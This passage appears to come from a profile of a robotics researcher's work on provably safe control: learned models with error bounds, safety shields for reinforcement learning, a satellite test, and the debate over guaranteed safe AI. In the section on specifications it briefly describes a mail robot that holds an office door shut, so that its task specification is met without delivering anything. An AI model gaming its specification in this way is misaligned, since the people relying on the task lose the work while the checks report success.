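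$$\kappa_{\text{deep}}(x,x')=\kappa(g(x),g(x')).$$

The network can use all the data to learn which states behave alike, while the Gaussian process predicts from a small sample. For a car model with five variables, Reed and colleagues trained the network on 50,000 points per action and gave the Gaussian process only 250.

For a three-variable car, building the first abstraction and computing a strategy took about 7 hours with the best deep kernel, compared with 81 hours with a plain Gaussian process. After two refinements, the deep kernel left 13% of the state space undetermined, compared with 20% for the plain Gaussian process. Plain Gaussian processes could not handle the five-variable car. The deep kernel took just under six hours and guaranteed a 95% chance of success from 44% of the state space, with 39% undetermined.

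The error estimate is reliable only if the network it depends on is good. In one of the four modes of a two-variable test system, the true value lay within two standard deviations of the prediction 21% of the time, instead of about 95%. The team fixed this by adding a layer or changing the training. Testing on new data can reveal such a fault but can't prove that none remains.

A deeper difficulty is that, in the architecture that performed best, the guarantee in effect requires the network to have learned the structure of the dynamics exactly. The network reduces each state to a single number for each coordinate the Gaussian process has to predict. If two states get the same number, the model assumes their true next values in that coordinate are identical. A network with even slight errors will usually break this assumption somewhere. The simulations agreed with the computed bounds, which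 suggests that the violations were harmless in those cases.

### Shields for controllers nobody has examined

In reinforcement learning the controller keeps changing, and it may be too large to analyse. A separate component called a shield makes that analysis unnecessary. It checks each action the controller chooses against a list of safe actions for the current state, and replaces any action that isn't on the list.

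The list should be as long as possible, because a learner needs room to explore. Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates*, compute such a list, or permissible strategy set, from a Gaussian process model and a piecewise barrier. Their program starts with every control and removes the worst ones until the rest are safe. The set grew as they added data.

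In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) build a shield for more complicated rules. For example, a robot that has been in a wet area must not enter its charging station until it has visited a drying area or waited three steps. They suggest reusing the data that engineers collect to train the controller. Deep kernel learning uses these data to produce a model with error bounds, and the program turns the model into an interval MDP. It then computes the worst-case probability of eventually breaking the rule, deletes every action that brings this probability to 5% or more, and repeats the process with the remaining actions until there are no more to delete. In any state that still has actions below 5%, a controller may choose freely among them, and the risk stays below 5%. If a state has no such action, the shield keeps the least dangerous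 one and the state counts as unverified.

The paper also claims that the list is the longest possible, which is not quite right. Suppose two states each have a harmless action and a risky one, which breaks the rule 3% of the time and otherwise leads to the other state. Taking both risky actions in turn gives a 5.9% risk of breaking the rule, so the program deletes both, although deleting one would be enough. This makes the shield stricter than necessary but no less safe.

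A more serious gap is that the shield treats the point-by-point error bound from Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian's 2024 paper as if it covered all the points in a cell at once. It also relies on the deep kernel's assumption about states that the network cannot distinguish.

In the two-variable experiments, the program took about 16 minutes to build the abstraction and less than a second to compute the shield. The researchers then simulated a million random starts for 1,000 steps each, and no run broke the rules.

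The harder test used an Earth-observing satellite in Basilisk, a flight-approved simulator. The satellite could point at the sun, send data down, slow its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn it) or photograph one of 32 targets. The model used six variables, 51,450 cells and 125,000 data points for each of the 35 actions. The satellite had to keep its battery above 20% and its wheels below a speed limit. Building the abstraction took 17 hours.

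Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their actions at random. All of them survived with the shield. Without it, they all failed well before completing ten orbits, usually because they ran out of power.

The theorem guarantees safety only for the next two steps, or two minutes, and only from the 59.6% of cells that passed. When the authors required permanent safety, the program found no safe action anywhere. They suspect that six variables leave out too much, since the recorded wheel speeds, for instance, do not include the direction of spin. The evidence for ten safe orbits therefore comes from a test, and the $3/n$ rule limits what it can show. The satellites also acted at random, so the experiment does not show how the shield would work with a trained controller, which might repeatedly try actions that the shield blocks. The authors say that this case needs more evidence.

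This shield also needs its data in advance, and the satellite required more than four million points. A simulator can supply them at no risk, but a real machine would have to collect them without the shield's protection. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), another group addressed this problem with a system that learns the unknown dynamics while the controller trains, and a backup policy that takes over when necessary. They prove that the machine stays safe with high probability both during and after learning. However, engineers must supply a safe backup policy before learning starts. For a satellite, this might be as simple as turning the panels to the sun, but a car in heavy traffic has no such obvious safe option.

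Two other papers address the same difficulty for systems modelled as Markov decision processes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield allows only behaviour that is safe for every model consistent with the data, and it loosens as the data improve. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and estimate the probabilities as the controller explores. They call balancing exploration and safety one of the main challenges. A strict shield may block the actions whose outcomes would show that it could safely be relaxed.

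## What does he see as unsolved, and how does his view fit the wider AI safety debate?

*Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018), a review of correct-by-construction synthesis, ends by explaining why engineers do not yet use the method widely. Motion planners and learned controllers do better at some popular tasks, such as reaching a goal in a cluttered room. Most robot software is hard to turn into a finite model, and writing specifications takes expertise in formal languages.

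They also warn that a finite model that is too detailed makes the computation intractable, while one that is too coarse stops resembling the machine, so the guarantee is no longer realistic. Humanoid robots tend to run into one problem or the other. In 2024, Lahijanian and colleagues still listed "scalability and feasibility challenges" on their poster, and the 91.2-hour run for a system with two state variables is an example. In a 2026 survey of the field, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues report that researchers increasingly prefer numerical methods to finite abstractions, and expect further progress to come from accepting somewhat weaker guarantees.

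The poster also mentions non-Gaussian noise, which does not follow a bell curve. The shape of the noise matters because safety often depends on rare, large disturbances. If gusts follow a bell curve, one more than five standard deviations from the mean comes about once in 1.7 million steps. If engineers know only the mean and standard deviation, the best general guarantee (Chebyshev's inequality) is that such gusts come at most once in 25 steps on average. Wrongly assuming a bell curve can therefore produce a certificate that greatly overstates safety, while assuming nothing about the shape can produce one too weak to be useful.

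Most of these methods also depend on knowing which state the machine is in. Lahijanian alluded to this difficulty in CU Boulder's 2020 profile with the phrase "problems using sensors underwater". Suppose a robot's position reading can be off by 30 cm in any direction and the cells are 10 cm wide. The robot could be in any of up to seven cells along each axis, or 49 on a flat map, and the computed strategy may prescribe different actions for them. Manganaris and colleagues found a few specification languages that handle either chance or incomplete observation, but none that handles both.

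### People, explanations and trust

In the same profile, Lahijanian said that long-term autonomy requires a better understanding of how people and robots interact. One of his questions was "How does the robot react if the human makes a mistake?" Kress-Gazit and colleagues had already listed human-robot interaction as an issue for future work, because a synthesis program needs a model of the person as well as the robot.

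Such models are hard to build. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry explain in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that engineers usually deal with an unknown environment by allowing it more behaviours than it really has. They warn that in city traffic this produces too many false alarms to be useful. For example, if the model allows pedestrians to run straight at the car, hardly any moving car can be proved safe. A model learned from data on real pedestrians would be less pessimistic, but its accuracy would depend on the data.

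Lahijanian also wants machines to explain their decisions in ways that people can check. Synthesis is one way to do this, because the program can produce a counterexample when no controller can satisfy a specification. In an example from the 2018 review, a robot delivering mail in an office building must reach Office A, but someone may shut the door. The program can report that every plan fails if the door stays shut, and suggest adding the assumption that it will eventually open. Anyone who knows the building can check that explanation. Lahijanian's 2021 seminar abstract describes a scheme for "easily-interpretable and verifiable explanations" of plans involving several agents.

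His earliest work on these questions concerned trust. He wrote *Social Trust* (2016) at Oxford with Marta Kwiatkowska, who led the work on safety and trust in a large robotics project there. They cite a fatal Tesla crash as evidence that engineering progress alone cannot guarantee a safe partnership between people and robots, and they call for researchers from several disciplines to develop a formal theory of trust.

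Lahijanian set out the technical questions in a 2017 article, *Defining trust helps robots behave*. Researchers would have to find out how to measure trust, how it changes over time and what kind of logic could express it. They would then need ways to verify specifications that involve trust and to design robots that meet them. For one proposed logic of trust, the general verification problem is undecidable, which means no program can solve every case, although restricted versions are manageable.

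The article also gives an example close to what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot joins its owner in a robbery because its goal is the owner's wellbeing. Lahijanian contrasts this with the moral behaviour people expect of robots. By 2024 he was listing "Public Trust and Adoption of Autonomous Systems" as an intended impact of his work, on a slide for a meeting of formal methods researchers (Lahijanian, 2024).

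### Who writes the specification?

Other researchers put more weight on the specification itself, although Kress-Gazit and colleagues do warn that people write specifications and make mistakes in them. Part of their review shows how subtle these mistakes can be. Many specifications for robots have the form

$$\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s,$$

which means that if the environment behaves as assumed ($\varphi_e$), the robot does its task ($\varphi_s$). Suppose the assumption is that the office door keeps opening, and the task is to keep delivering mail. If the model lets the robot park against the door and hold it shut, the robot can make the assumption false. The implication is then true, so the robot has met its specification without delivering anything. The standard algorithm in the review counts this as a win for the robot.

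A program could instead learn the specification from people, as in Lahijanian's submarine project. Manganaris and colleagues note that the richer specification languages allow too many possible formulas to search, and that recordings of behaviour give little guidance about which one is right. If an operator stayed at least five metres above the seabed on three dives, the recordings don't show whether five metres was a rule or a coincidence. A finite recording also cannot show that a requirement applies forever.

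Cameras make the problem harder. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify software that tells people apart from other objects, and suggest that engineers may not need to. Engineers could instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. That is much easier to write down, but it makes the model harder to build, because a proof about distances depends on how often the camera misses an object.

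An example from Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, makes this concrete. A car at position $x$, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, can stop before a sign at position $m$ if

$$v^2 \le 2b(m-x).$$

The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second when it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The proof takes $m$ as given, but a real car has to estimate it from camera images. If the software places the sign five metres too far away, a car that brakes at the last permitted moment stops five metres past the sign, even though the theorem is still correct.

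Fulton and colleagues suggest proving more limited properties of vision software, for example that objects do not vanish between frames and that certain changes in lighting do not alter the result. Proving such properties would catch some errors, but a network that consistently classified every closed road as open could still satisfy them all.

### Guaranteed safe AI

No public statement by Lahijanian on language models, loss of control over AI, catastrophic risk or regulation can be found. His CU Boulder page lists "Safe AI" as a keyword, and the 2024 poster names regulators, including the Federal Aviation Administration, as potential stakeholders, but neither gives his position on these subjects. His methods can still be compared with proposals from the wider debate.

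The closest proposal is guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define by three parts. Lahijanian's method has a counterpart for each:

| Part | Guaranteed safe AI | Lahijanian's method |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world | A learned model of the machine's motion with error bounds, turned into an interval MDP |
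| Safety specification | Describes which effects are acceptable | A formula such as $G(\neg O) \wedge F(D_1) \wedge F(D_2)$ |
| Verifier | Provides the guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model | A model checker or a barrier certificate |

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation as a guarantee. They also want the world model to err on the side of caution where feasible, as an interval MDP does through its intervals. A robot controller with a valid certificate would be a small example of what they propose.

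It would be a very small one. In Lahijanian's experiments, engineers can list everything the model has to track, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and every action the machine can take. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers both systems in safety-critical settings and AI with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence. Such an AI might write any text or computer program, and the effects would depend on how people used them. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. That works well for "keep out of region $O$", but it is hard to know what the model could safely leave out when the specification is "do not seriously harm anyone".

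### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson centres his case against the proposal on this difficulty in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the physical world comes with no complete set of rules. In his example, engineers verified that the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing. He cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

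His second argument is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

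Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. This fairly describes the satellite shield, whose theorem covers two minutes. Lahijanian had accepted Dickson's main premise years earlier, in the 2018 review. He and his co-authors write there that a correct controller "does not mean that a robot will never fail", because success depends on how faithful the model is.

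Zac Hatfield-Dodds is similarly sceptical. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the biological proposals would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but does not consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

Supporters reply that the critics are attacking a more extreme proposal. Dickson writes that advocates mostly want proofs of a zero failure rate, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues allows a limit on the probability of failure. A reader's response published with Dickson's essay adds that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification would cover what the machine produces, which is a bounded task like Lahijanian's. This reply is convincing for known pathogens, but the machine could still make a dangerous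 sequence that nobody had thought to prohibit.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) calls the objections by Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive she knows of. In the comments on the post, a critic responded to the claim that the approach is meant for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology by asking how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. Another comment dismissed as "risible" the idea that models can be both sound and tight enough to prove anything useful.

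Lahijanian's results suggest that the second critic goes too far, at least for simple machines. When the error bounds are valid, a cautious model of a two-variable system can support a useful guarantee. But the satellite model was already too cautious to guarantee permanent safety, so a useful guarantee for human psychology seems a long way off.

### Proving that the risk is small enough

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, take a position between testing and full proof. They would give up on proving that a machine is safe in every situation, and prove instead that its overall failure rate is below a threshold $\theta$. Engineers would use formal methods for the situations simple enough to verify, and statistics for the rest. Outside the verified region, it is enough to show that

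$$\hat p + e_{\text{sampling}} + e_{\text{machine}} + e_{\text{surroundings}} < \theta.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the failure rate in simulation and $e_{\text{sampling}}$ is the error from running a limited number of trials. The other two terms measure how much the simulated machine and surroundings differ from the real ones.

More trials reduce only the sampling error. By the $3/n$ rule, three million simulated trips without a failure put the simulated failure rate below about one in a million. If the simulator leaves out a hazard that causes one failure in every 100,000 real trips, the true rate is ten times that limit, and further simulation won't reveal it. The proposal quantifies the modelling problem but does not solve it, and he and his colleagues acknowledge that the last two terms are hard to calculate.

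Lahijanian's methods already produce probabilities, but He and colleagues criticise methods of this type, which build an explicit model of the uncertainty. To cover every rare case, such a model has to allow for so much that the proved risk becomes too large to be useful. For aircraft, they cite a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours, whereas Lahijanian's group often aims for a safety probability of 0.95, which allows a risk of one in twenty over the period covered. The actual risk may be far lower, as in the lane-keeping example, but a regulator could rely only on the proved figure.

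### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of long-standing mathematical conjectures in a form that a computer can check step by step. Proofs that would once have taken experts years may soon take little time. In Lahijanian's field, this could lead to new theorems about error bounds and fewer mistakes in published ones. For example, a proof checker would have rejected the faulty argument for the norm formula in the 2022 paper.

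However, mathematicians agree on precisely what a conjecture means before anyone proves it. Designers still have to decide what a robot should do and measure how it moves. An AI could help with both, but even a valid proof would not show whether the camera had located the stop sign correctly.
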